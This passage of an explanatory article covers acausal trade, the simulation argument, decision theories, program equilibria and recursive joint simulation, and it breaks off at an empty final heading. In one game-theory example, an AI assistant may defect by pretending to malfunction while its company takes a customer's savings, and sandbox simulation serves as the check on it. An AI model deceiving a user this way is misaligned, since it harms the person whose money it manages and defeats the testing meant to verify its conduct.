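# Acausal trade among simulators and simulated agents, and what cryptographic sim-blockers would change

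## The simulation argument, sim-blockers and acausal trade

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other. They may live too far apart for light ever to travel between them, or in different possible universes, so neither can make an offer or punish a cheat. Each does what the other wants only because it predicts that the other does the same.

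One way to predict an agent is to run a computation that contains it and see what it does. Anyone who runs a computation containing other agents or observers is a simulator. Simulators also feature in a separate body of work on whether people should suspect that they live inside such a computation. If several simulators run the same observers, no single simulator determines what those observers should expect or how they choose. A simulator might care about this enough to try to stop the others from running them.

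### Bostrom's argument and Chalmers's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known simulation argument in 2003. It concerns "ancestor simulations", in which a technologically mature civilisation recreates a history like its own past in enough detail that the people inside are conscious. Such a civilisation would have more than enough computing power to do this. Bostrom estimated that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a second, using less than a millionth of its capacity (cited in Thomas 2021, *Simulation expectation*).

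The argument turns on a fraction, which the philosopher David Chalmers examines in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a companion to Chalmers's 2022 book on virtual worlds. Let P be the share of human-level civilisations that survive to maturity, I the share of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If every simulation holds about as many people as one real history, the share of people with human-type experiences who are simulated is

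P × I × N / (P × I × N + 1).

If, for illustration, one civilisation in ten survives, one survivor in a hundred is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, then P × I × N is 1,000 and 99.9% of people with human-type experiences are simulated. With N still at a million, the share would drop to half only if P × I fell to one in a million. So at least one of three things holds: almost no civilisation reaches maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. Bostrom does not conclude that the third holds, and *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* puts his credence in living in a simulation at around 20% and Chalmers's at roughly 25%.

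Chalmers prefers a shorter form of the argument, given in *Précis of Reality+*. Its premises are that if there are no sim blockers, most humanlike beings are sims, and that if most humanlike beings are sims, we are probably sims. A "sim" is a simulated being, and a "humanlike" being has roughly our sorts of conscious experience. A "sim blocker" is any fact that keeps humanlike sims from greatly outnumbering humanlike nonsims. Chalmers offers six examples. Nonsims might die out before they make sims, or might choose not to make any. Intelligent sims might be impossible, or conscious sims might be impossible. Simulators might avoid making conscious sims in particular, or sims might need too much computer power.

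Bostrom's two escape routes are the first two items on that list, and Chalmers finds it arbitrary to treat the rest as background assumptions. The appendices add two more possibilities. Nonsims might create more nonsims (robots with human-type experiences, say) than sims, or we might be the only humanlike nonsims and happen never to make sims. The appendices also correct the argument's logic. The premises support high confidence in the disjunction "there are sim blockers or we are sims", which is weaker than the conclusion that either some blocker holds or we should be confident that we are sims.

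*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* defends the blocker about choice by appealing to simulators' self-interest. Sims who become advanced enough may build simulations of their own, whose inhabitants may do the same, and every layer draws on the computers at the bottom. Those computers are finite, so adding simulations will eventually exceed their capacity, and the resulting failure could end every layer that depends on them. Simulators lower down might also protect themselves by switching off any simulation whose inhabitants start running their own. A civilisation that cannot tell whether it is a sim therefore has a selfish reason never to run simulations.

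This objection has some force, but it refutes less than it seems to. Peter Godfrey-Smith had raised a different one, doubting that simulators would have the motive, and Chalmers's (2024) reply to him in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* also applies here. Someone who doubts that anyone will choose to simulate is favoring one of the argument's own disjuncts. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to conscious humanlike sims being possible, and 10% to nonsims making many of them, still ends up with a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are sims. The fear also partly undermines itself, because if it stopped everyone from simulating, nobody would be a sim and there would be nothing to fear. The philosopher Preston Greene has studied this instability, and *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* acknowledges it.

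### From "most observers like me are sims" to "I probably am"

The simulation argument moves from the premise that most humanlike beings are sims to the conclusion that any one of them should think it is probably a sim. Thomas explains this step with a smoker who knows that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer. With nothing else to go on, the smoker should put their own chance at 1/15. Smokers are the reference class here, meaning the set of cases that the reasoner belongs to and takes a frequency from. The inference works only if the reasoner's other information has little bearing on the matter.

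Arguments about sims usually rely on an indifference principle. If I am certain that a fraction x of the beings with experiences exactly like mine are sims, I should be x confident that I am one. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning self-location because it concerns where the reasoner is in the world, not only what the world is like. The appendices retell a case by the philosopher Adam Elga in which Dr. Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. The Earth's defenders make ten exact duplicates of him and tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. If Dr. Evil thinks he is equally likely to be any of the eleven, his chance of being a duplicate is 10/11, so he should not press it.

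Many philosophers think he may keep believing that he is the original. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, distinguishes four readings of Bostrom's indifference principle and finds that none of them supports the conclusion. *Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further, arguing that even someone who knows that 999 of 1,000 subjectively identical observers are unsimulated need not be nearly certain of being unsimulated. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) rejects counting copies altogether. It holds that what a person should expect depends on what an ideal method of induction would predict from that person's present state, however many machines are running that state.

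Chalmers falls back on a weaker principle, that one should be indifferent among beings with one's experiences unless there is some special reason to favour some of them. This seems about right to me in ordinary cases, such as his zoo example. If nine out of ten zoo "zebras" are perfect-looking holograms, a visitor who happens to face a real zebra should still be 90% confident of facing a hologram.

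The choice of reference class also remains open. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) argues that the class must be at least as large as the population the question is about. For example, a Welsh woman who wonders what share of people in the UK are Welsh goes wrong if her reference class includes only herself, because her calculation then doesn't depend on the size of the population.

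Thomas raises an objection that holds even if one accepts indifference. The classic argument needs evidence that sims greatly outnumber nonsims, which depends partly on how many people live in the ground level of reality. But if we are sims, as the argument is meant to show, we know next to nothing about the ground level and so lack the evidence the argument needs.

The fix is to ask what ratio of sims to nonsims I should expect *if I am not a sim*, when my evidence about the ground level is presumably good. In Thomas's example, given that I am a nonsim, there is a 90% chance that there are no sims in my reference class and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every nonsim. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The relative weights are 9 for "no sims exist, and I am a nonsim", 1 for "many sims exist, and I am a nonsim", and 100 for "many sims exist, and I am one of them". So although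 the existence of many sims looked improbable at the start, the odds of my being a sim are at least 100 to 10, or ten to one.

Even with the repair, it is hard to decide how much of my evidence should define the reference class. If the class is defined by nearly everything I know, few sims will match it, but aולarger class leaves out evidence that may bear on whether I am a sim. Thomas's example of such evidence is our knowledge that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, which a simulator trying to save resources would fake. Thomas tentatively replies that only the appearance of a vast universe should count, but this will not persuade a reader who thinks we plainly know more than appearances.

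For trade between worlds, how a reasoner divides its credence among its possible locations matters more than whether its chance of being a sim is 20% or 91%. The weight it gives each instance of an observer is called that instance's measure. Indifference gives every instance the same measure, but other rules can assign different ones.

### Acausal trade in numbers

Acausal trade builds on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The LessWrong reference article *acausal trade* traces the idea through Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same answer and therefore cooperate. Acausal trade doesn't require the players to be alike. They may want different things, and neither needs proof that the other exists,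 only an estimate of how probable that is.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example with two traders. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. A unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her, whoever spends it. Bob's goals have diminishing returns for each spender, so x units from either person are worth √(2x) to him. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16.

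If Alice now spends 2 of her units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3 of his on hers, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11. Bob gets √4 from his own remaining 2 units and √4 from Alice's 2, for a total of 4. Both are better off because Alice's first units do far more for Bob than the last units he would have spent on himself. The formulas are Treutlein's, but this bargain is an illustration.

| Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Bob gives 3 | Bob keeps all |
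|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives 2** | 11, 4 | 8, 5.16 |
| **Alice keeps all** | 13, 2 | 10, 3.16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. They cannot sign a contract, and neither will ever see what the other did.

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Alice's act has no effect on Bob's. Whatever the other does, Alice gains 2 by keeping her units and Bob gains about 1.16 by keeping his, so both keep their units and end up with 10 and 3.16 respectively. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that it would be foolish for anyone to cooperate with a causal decision theorist in such a case, since the causal decision theorist would not return the favour.

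Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. If Alice and Bob reason in similar ways, her giving is evidence that he gives. Let q be the probability that Bob gives if she gives, and r the probability that he gives if she keeps. Giving is worth 8 + 3q to her and keeping is worth 10 + 3r, so she should give only if q exceeds r by more than two thirds. Bob should give only if the corresponding gap for him exceeds about 0.58. Near-copies would easily meet both thresholds, but agents who reason only loosely alike would not, so the advice "evidential reasoners cooperate" should specify how strong the correlation must be.

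Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that would have been best to adopt before it learned which situation it was in. LessWrong describes acausal trade as a special case of this theory. Alice might adopt the policy "give 2 if Bob's policy is to give 3 in return, and otherwise keep". If Bob can predict her policy, he does best to meet the condition. A policy of giving unconditionally would be a mistake because Bob could foresee it, keep everything, and leave her with 8.

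Evidential and updateless decision theories give different advice when an agent already knows that its partner is absent. An example on LessWrong has one agent that values only time and another that values only space. Suppose, for illustration, that one coin toss decides which of them will exist and another decides whether its world is rich in time or in space. The agent can produce 10 units for the goal its world favours or 1 unit for the other. Before the tosses, the time-lover expects 2.75 units if both agents would always serve themselves, and 5 if each would serve whichever goal its world favours. So an updateless time-lover that wakes up alone in a space-rich world produces 10 units for an agent that does not exist there, and gives up the 1 unit it could have produced for itself. An evidential reasoner that has updated on its situation would produce the 1 unit for itself, because nothing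 it does is evidence that it will be repaid. Many people will find the updateless advice perverse here, but its defenders reply that agents who would refuse to follow it do worse on average.

Treutlein uses "acausal trade" when agents reach agreement by simulating each other and "evidential cooperation" when they rely on the similarity of their reasoning, but doubts that there is a principled distinction between the two.

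### Why a causal reasoner may still take notice

Simulation gives an Alice who reasons causally a way to take part in acausal trade, which she would otherwise seem to have no reason to do. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with Newcomb's problem, where an agent sees $1,000 in a clear box and may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent who reasons causally would normally take both, since the contents are fixed.

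But if the predictor made its forecast by simulating the agent, the agent facing the boxes might be that simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. At even odds, taking one box has an expected gain of $499,500 over taking both, and it breaks even when the chance of being the simulation is about one in a thousand. As a commenter in the discussion of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* points out, the simulated agent acts before the predictor decides, so its choice influences the prediction through ordinary forward causation. The calculation assumes that the simulated agent cares about the money the original will get, which a purely selfish copy might not.

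The same reasoning applies to Alice. Suppose Bob runs one copy of her and gives his 3 units if and only if the copy gives 2. Giving then brings her goals 3 units in Bob's world if she is the copy and loses them 2 if she is the original. At even odds, her expected gain from giving is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so she makes the trade without appealing to evidence or policies. She gains from giving if her credence that she is the copy is above 40%.

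Because of that threshold, it matters how the agent assigns credence to being the simulation. Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that simulates the agent only half the time and otherwise guesses at random. An agent that splits its credence evenly between those two cases, and then evenly among the copies within each, has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. One that gives more weight to the case with more copies arrives at 1/3. Either is more than enough for the two boxes, but neither would persuade Alice. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, observes that this kind of uncertainty makes decision theories' reasoning "more updateless", because the agent has to choose before it knows which position it occupies. Cooper and colleagues' methods need the predictor's behaviour to vary smoothly with the agent's policy. Where it jumps, there are cases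 in which no reasonable assignment of credences makes causal advice agree with the best policy.

### Two senses of "sim-blocker"

In Chalmers's sense, a sim blocker is a fact about the world as a whole that keeps sims from greatly outnumbering nonsims, whether or not anyone intends that result. For example, conscious sims might be impossible, or civilisations might refrain from making them out of fear.

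A cryptographic sim-blocker is a tool that a simulator uses deliberately to stop others from simulating, reading or steering a particular state. The idea comes from a short comment on the LessWrong post *computational irreducibility challenges the simulation*, which discusses processes that nobody can predict faster than by running them step by step. The tool need not be a sim-blocker in Chalmers's sense, because a world where every simulator guards its states this way could still hold a trillion sims for every nonsim. It changes who can run whom, and therefore who can predict whom and whose copies an observer has to count. From here on, the discussion concerns this tool.

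Suppose several simulators that cannot reach one another could each run the same observer-rich state, meaning a state of a world or computation that contains many observers. Would one of them gain by preventing the others from running, reading or steering that state, and could any device do this? If so, would agents in separate worlds have more reason to trade with each other, or would they lose the predictions that trade depends on?

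## How agents that never meet can predict each other and trade

Alice and Bob live in worlds that never interact, so each needs a reason to expect the other to keep the bargain. Bob could run a copy of Alice and watch what it does. He could also reason about her program without running it, as programmers can sometimes do to show what a piece of code will return. If he doesn't know which Alice exists, he could simulate a sample of the civilisations that might exist and treat all of them according to the averages he finds. Or he could set aside particular partners and work out which norms almost any civilisation would arrive at independently.

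Running a copy is the most direct of these methods, and game theorists have worked out a good deal about when it helps.

### Paying to simulate a partner

In the simplest case, only one side can simulate the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a customer deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage their $100,000 in savings. Bobble chooses the AI's instructions in advance. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which the customer and Bobble share equally. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction while Bobble takes all $150,000. A customer who expects the AI to defect declines, and the customer and Bobble each miss out on $25,000.

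Bobble now shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, the customer can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. The AI cannot react to having been tested. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| Payoffs (customer, Bobble) | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate, and trust only a cooperative AI** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

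Bobble would always cooperate if the customer always simulated, so the $7,000 spent on simulation would be wasted, but it would always defect if the customer always trusted it blindly. In a Nash equilibrium with simulation (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own), both sides therefore randomise. Let d be the chance that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, blind trust is worth 25 − 125d to the customer and simulation is worth 18 − 25d, and these are equal when d is 7%. Bobble earns 25 if it cooperates and an average of 150 times the chance of blind trust if it defects. These are equal when the customer trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average, the customer gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000 compared with no deal.

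When simulation is cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but the customer still simulates five-sixths of the time because that fraction depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If a simulation costs c thousand dollars, Bobble defects c% of the time. This arrangement works up to a price of $20,000, above which the customer prefers to walk away. The earlier failure also remains possible. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, even a $7,000 simulation isn't worth the money, and the customer leaves without running one.

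Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation generally brings this kind of improvement when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. Suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could publicly commit to a move before the simulator responded. Then, except in some games with ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that both prefer to every original one, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

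In other games, simulation can do harm, sometimes to the simulator itself. When one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In another game, the simulated player has a move that is best whatever the simulator does. That move gives the simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. But if the simulator can simulate without giving up any payoff, the simulated player can switch to the other move and count on the simulator to notice and adapt. The simulator then gets 1 and the simulated player gets 2.

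The ability to simulate a partner can leave both sides worse off. Suppose a founder invites a partner to join a start-up that would be worth 100 to each of them, and the partner will protect his share with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so the founder wouldn't try to steal the money. But if simulation takes little compute, the founder can simulate the partner, learn the password and steal the money. The partner foresees this and never joins, so neither of them gets the 100.

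These results assume that simulation is perfectly reliable and predicts even the other player's coin tosses. They also don't help Alice and Bob, whose bargain is a prisoner's dilemma, not a trust game. If Bob simulates Alice, sees that she will give, and then does whatever is best for him, he keeps his units. For their trade to work, each has to follow a rule that makes their own giving depend on the other's.

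### Why mutual prediction need not go on forever

Suppose Alice's rule is "give if Bob gives" and Bob's is "give if Alice gives". To apply his rule, Bob simulates Alice, who simulates Bob, who simulates Alice, and so on, so the simulation never produces an answer.

Game theorists study this problem with program games. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code and returns a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one. The economist Preston McAfee and others found in the 1980s that such an equilibrium can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Their program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. This requires no simulation, but two players who write the same idea slightly differently will defect against each other. The method is therefore of little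 use to agents in separate worlds, who cannot agree on the exact code.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less fragile program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. The paper compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

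When two such programs play each other, each program in the chain either cooperates outright, with probability ε, which ends the chain, or makes exactly one further call. The chance that the chain is still going after k calls is (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, and the average number of calls is 1/ε. If ε is 1%, a chain averages 100 calls, and only about one in 23,000 runs past 1,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that called it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate.

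To see whether anyone would gain by submitting something else, take the payoffs that Oesterheld (2022) uses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Suppose my opponent submits the ε program and I submit one that cooperates with probability c. The opponent then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and my average payoff comes to

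1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

If ε is below 2/3, my expected payoff rises with c and reaches 3 when I always cooperate. If ε is above 2/3, the opponent cooperates so often regardless of what I do that I do better by always defecting. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3, as long as at least one program has an ε above zero so that the calls end.

The limits are tighter for Alice and Bob. If Bob gives outright with probability ε, Alice can get 10 + 3ε by keeping everything and 11 by giving, so Bob's ε must be at most a third. The same calculation for Bob limits Alice's ε to about 0.42.

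A program can also predict its opponent by proof instead of simulation. A proof-based program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs do cooperate. No computer can search through every possible proof, but versions that only search proofs up to a certain length, such as a million characters, also cooperate.

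Oesterheld shows that the ε program and three proof-based programs all cooperate with one another, though one of the three, PrudentBot, does so only under a condition. PrudentBot is designed not to cooperate with programs that would cooperate with anyone, so it requires a proof that its opponent defects with at least probability θ against a program that always defects. An ε program with ε at 10% defects against that program 90% of the time, so PrudentBot cooperates with it if θ is 0.9 but defects if θ is 0.95. The programs' compatibility matters for acausal trade because traders who have never communicated are more likely to each choose some member of a family of programs than to choose the same one.

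It is less clear which takes more computing, proving things about another agent or simulating it. Andrew Critch, who proved the version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that agents need much less computing to write out arguments about one another than to run nested simulations. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, while anyone who has the network can run it. Critch seems right about agents with clean, readable designs, and Cooper and colleagues seem right about most others.

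Players in program games receive each other's source code, but an acausal trader such as Alice has no copy of Bob's. She has to infer from general knowledge which programs are likely to exist, and her proof or simulation can be no better than that guess.

### Recursive joint simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the players watch the same simulation instead of each running their own. Two AI agents play a prisoner's dilemma once. Before they choose, a device simulates the two of them playing it and shows them the result.

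A single simulation is not enough to make agents cooperate. Agents who have just watched a simulation know they are in the real world, where their choice can no longer influence anyone, so they defect. The simulated agents expect this and therefore have no reason to cooperate either.

The simulated agents therefore need a device of their own, and so do the agents that device simulates. To stop the regress, each device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running a simulation when it is used. The pair that gets no simulation has to play immediately. The pair one level up watches and then plays, and so on, until the real agents have seen every level below them. Only the real agents' moves determine the payoffs, which are all that any agent, real or simulated, cares about.

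Suppose everyone cooperates unless a defection has occurred at some level below. An agent that has seen only cooperation doesn't know how many levels lie above it. With a refusal rate of 1%, the chance that it is in the real world is 1%. If it defects there, it gets 4. If it defects in a simulation, every level above will defect and the real payoff will be 1. Defecting therefore gives an average payoff of 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting for any refusal rate up to 2/3, the same limit as for ε, because the two calculations have the same form.

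The main theorem is that this set-up is strategically equivalent to repeating the original game, with each round counting a little less than the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. Acausal traders normally cannot punish a cheat, but nested simulations let these agents retaliate within a game they play only once.

The recursive device uses the whole history, while the ε program uses only the latest move, so the device allows many more agreements. By a folk theorem, if refusals are rare enough, the players can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each of them more than the others could hold them down to. With the payoffs above, that means each player must average more than 1.

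Not all of these agreements are fair. One player could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect forever if the other refuses. The victim's average payoff would be about 2.7 and the bully's about 3.1. In the extreme case, the victim would cooperate while the bully defects almost two thirds of the time, and would average barely above 1. Kovarik and colleagues reply that agents would have to agree to use the device, and would probably agree only if everyone expected to gain. That rules out agreements worse than having no device, but still allows a lot of bullying.

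This kind of cooperation also avoids two disputes about acausal trade. First, causal reasoning is enough to justify it, as it is for an Alice who may be Bob's copy. Second, most rules for assigning credence to one's location give the same result here. They differ mostly when several copies face exactly the same choice, but here each agent knows how many simulations lie below it before it chooses, and exactly one pair of agents ever chooses after seeing that number.

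Cooperation depends on the agents being unable to tell a simulation from the real world, but a capable agent might expose the difference with a randomly chosen experiment. It also requires that there be no known limit on how deeply simulations can be nested. If everyone knew that the device could never go beyond 1,000 levels, an agent that saw the maximum number below it would know it was real and would defect. The agents one level down would foresee this and have no reason to cooperate, and so on to the bottom. Every physical computer has such a limit, though agents who don't know where it lies might still cooperate.

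Alice and Bob's most serious difficulty is that they have no device they can both watch. Cooper and colleagues' programs almost avoid the need for one. Each program uses a shared sequence of random numbers to determine how many levels lie below it, then runs all the players' programs at lower levels by giving them shortened versions of the sequence. No program can determine whether it received the full sequence. But separate worlds have no shared source of randomness. The digits of π would not work as a substitute, because a program that received them with the beginning cut off could detect that it was in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that work by simulation cannot sustain all the agreements that program games in general allow.

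They also show why it is hard to trade with more than one partner. A player with two partners might simulate each of them with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperate outright, and each simulated player would do the same. Every simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 10%, that is 1.8, so the tenth level has about 357 simulations on average, and the process may never end. It is certain to end only if ε is at least one half. By the same reasoning, a player with a million partners would have to cooperate outright in all but one case in a million, so its partners would have no reason to give anything back.

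Choosing one partner at random to simulate keeps the chain of simulations from branching, but it can leave a player unable to tell whom to punish. In one example, player 1 can punish either of two others for defecting. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have been cheating, or may have been punishing player 3 for cheating.

### Too many civilisations to simulate

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in a short note, *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* (2026), that our world is the kind that acausal traders would simulate. We seem to live shortly before civilisation becomes able to lock in deals. A simulation of this period would show who ends up with power after artificial general intelligence arrives, what they value, and whether they want to trade. Even if somebody runs the simulation for entertainment or social science, they can still sell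 the results to traders in their own universe.

People who replied to the note found several gaps in this argument. People who produce information that others could use often never sell it. Entertainers might rerun an event ten times and continue from the most exciting result, which would make their simulations poor evidence of what real civilisations do. Some simulators might run their simulations so late that little was left to trade. These points weaken the title's claim about every simulation. They do less to weaken the more modest claim that a trader who wanted to know about civilisations like ours would look at this period.

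One respondent doubted that acausal trade happens at all. They argued that there is no formal solution to decision theory that anyone can be confident in, so nobody can derive acausal trade from one. The simulators might also follow a theory that doesn't recommend it, and we might have nothing they want. Davidson answered that causal decision theory already allows trade based on simulations, that evidential and updateless theories seem to support acausal trade too, and that a few powerful agents following any of these theories would be enough. The respondent was not persuaded, arguing that nobody in decision theory thought updatelessness worth investigating for the field's first half century, and that people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas.

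Davidson has the better case on the narrow question, since an agent that may be a simulation can have causal reasons to trade. But this shows only that certain agents would trade in certain situations, not how common such agents are. The doubter's caution about how common they are seems right.

The same person raised a more practical objection. The multiverse contains too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all, so a trader can only simulate a sample and use the statistics to decide how to treat everyone. A civilisation could then benefit from traders that never simulated it in particular, without contributing its share. If enough civilisations do this, the trade may collapse.

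Davidson replied that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each also appears in a million simulations. More civilisations means more simulators. A stable arrangement might then be for each civilisation to give nice things only to those it sees giving nice things to the civilisations they simulate.

The arithmetic supports the first part of this reply. If there are N civilisations and each simulates m others at random, each appears in m simulations on average, however large N is. But two civilisations will almost never simulate each other. The expected number of civilisations that I simulate and that also simulate me is m²/N, which is 10^-18 if m is a million and N is 10^30. So instead of repaying the civilisations that help me, I have to reward strangers for rewarding other strangers.

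Trade through gifts can survive free riding if enough of the gifts go only to civilisations that also give. Suppose, for illustration, that each gift uses 1 unit of the giver's resources and is worth 3 units to the recipient, and that every civilisation makes m gifts and receives m on average. A civilisation that stops giving saves m units. If every giver first simulates the recipient to check that it gives too, that civilisation loses gifts worth 3m, so it does better to keep giving. If givers instead allocate a share s of their gifts using statistics alone, a free rider still receives those gifts and loses only 3m(1 − s). Free riding is then the better choice once s exceeds two thirds. The free-rider objection is therefore much stronger against trade that relies mainly on statistics than against trade in which simulators check whom they reward.

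Checking takes a lot of computation, though. To see how a civilisation treats the million others that it simulates, the trader has to run those simulations too, and each of them contains a million more. Cooper and colleagues describe the same growth for programs with several partners. If the trader looks at only one of the million, the problem of blame returns, because a civilisation that seems stingy may have been punishing a free rider. Davidson also suggests that when a simulated civilisation runs its own simulations, the trader could insert their own universe there. This would show how that civilisation treats someone like the trader, but it wouldn't make the original civilisation any more likely to simulate them.

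Evidential reasoning can remove the incentive to free-ride without any checking. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. They can spend their resources on simulations of themselves or on something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values the shared good only a thousandth as much as simulations of themselves, but if all of them switch to it, each gets a million times as much of it and is a thousand times better off. Each would still prefer that only the others switch, but an evidential reasoner whose choice is correlated with everyone else's expects the others to switch only if it does too.

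Her gain depends on how many correlated agents share her values about the common good, compared with how many share her private ones. Forethought argues that with enough agents, even a correlation of 1% could matter a lot. As a rough check, if her switching raises each of the other people's chance of switching by one percentage point, she can expect about 10,000 more of them to switch, because her choice is evidence about theirs. Since the good is worth a thousandth as much to her, she gains about ten times what she gives up. But the argument gives causal reasoners no reason to switch, and it is hard to know whether even a 1% correlation with strange minds is realistic.

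Some readers think there are too many possible partners for acausal trade to work. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an introductory post, objects that stories about two agents who model each other in detail are misleading. The commenter argues that a trader knows only what it can deduce about the universe in general, and that there are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe. Another commenter adds that for every possible partner who wants one thing, others would want something different or the opposite, just as many possible gods might compete for a believer in Pascal's wager.

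These are good objections to meeting the demands of any partner one has only imagined. They apply less to a trader with evidence about which civilisations tend to arise, because it can weigh the likely demands against each other and ignore those that cancel out. It is unclear whether anyone could gather such evidence, and humans have very little now.

### Trading with everyone through norms

Critch's *Acausal normalcy* proposes dropping trade with particular partners. In the usual example of such trade, a civilisation that cares about animals makes beautiful paperclips for one that wants them, and the second civilisation gives some animals happy lives in return. Critch thinks it is more efficient to work out what the whole population of civilisations would value or tolerate, because many partners would then reward the same act. Reaching agreement this way depends on arguments, not simulations,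 and Critch sees moral philosophy as a rough version of the process that humanity has practised for a long time.

The mathematical model is a relative of Löb's theorem called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone in some group follows a norm, and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose the members are disposed to follow the norm once they can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. Then they will follow it, for these reasons:

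1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, as a matter of plain logic.
2. So if x is provable, "□x → x" is provable.
3. By the members' disposition, x then holds. This establishes that □x → x.
4. Since steps 1 to 3 are a proof of "□x → x", that statement is provable.
5. By the members' disposition again, x holds.

No agent has to simulate another, and the reasoning is the same few lines long whether there are two civilisations or a billion. But the result applies only to agents that already have the disposition, so anyone who wants to rely on it still needs reason to think that others have it.

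Critch's main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing them without the consent of whoever is on the other side. Cells, bodies, homes and states all have boundaries, so almost any civilisation would have the concept. The norm would require aliens to get our consent in some way before visiting Earth. A commenter suggests that concern for happiness and suffering may also be widespread, because beings that are small compared with their world probably have to learn by reward and punishment.

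Critch returns to the idea in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), which builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination without communication. If two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but can't contact each other to settle where or when, they will probably both try the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers join them, each person should be more confident in that answer, because large groups are easier to predict than individuals. For example, if 60% of civilisations lean towards some answer, one picked at random will favour it 60% of the time, while the majority of a random sample of 101 will favour it about 98% of the time. When everyone is also trying to match everyone else, even a small lead can grow into near-unanimous agreement.

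Critch asks which moral verdicts would win such a game if every kind of intelligent civilisation took part and all knew that they were trying to give the same answer. The question of whether lying is bad, other things being equal, might have a fairly natural winner. But the result may depend on the wording. One commenter on *Schelling Goodness* imagines a civilisation that happily steals from outsiders. It might agree that "stealing is bad" is the expected answer, but find the question unnatural. If asked separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from others, it might expect everyone to agree that the first is bad and the second is good.

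Guessing the winning answer correctly doesn't by itself give a civilisation a reason to act on it. The game stipulates that everyone is trying to agree, but real civilisations may not be. Critch also says these norms are not so compelling that AI systems would automatically discover and obey them. A civilisation that knows the norm and expects nobody to check on it can still free-ride, unless it reasons evidentially or happens to care about the norm. So norms can help traders work out what to offer without studying each partner, but they don't replace the simulations or correlations that give a partner a reason to deliver.

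### Is acausal trade impossible?

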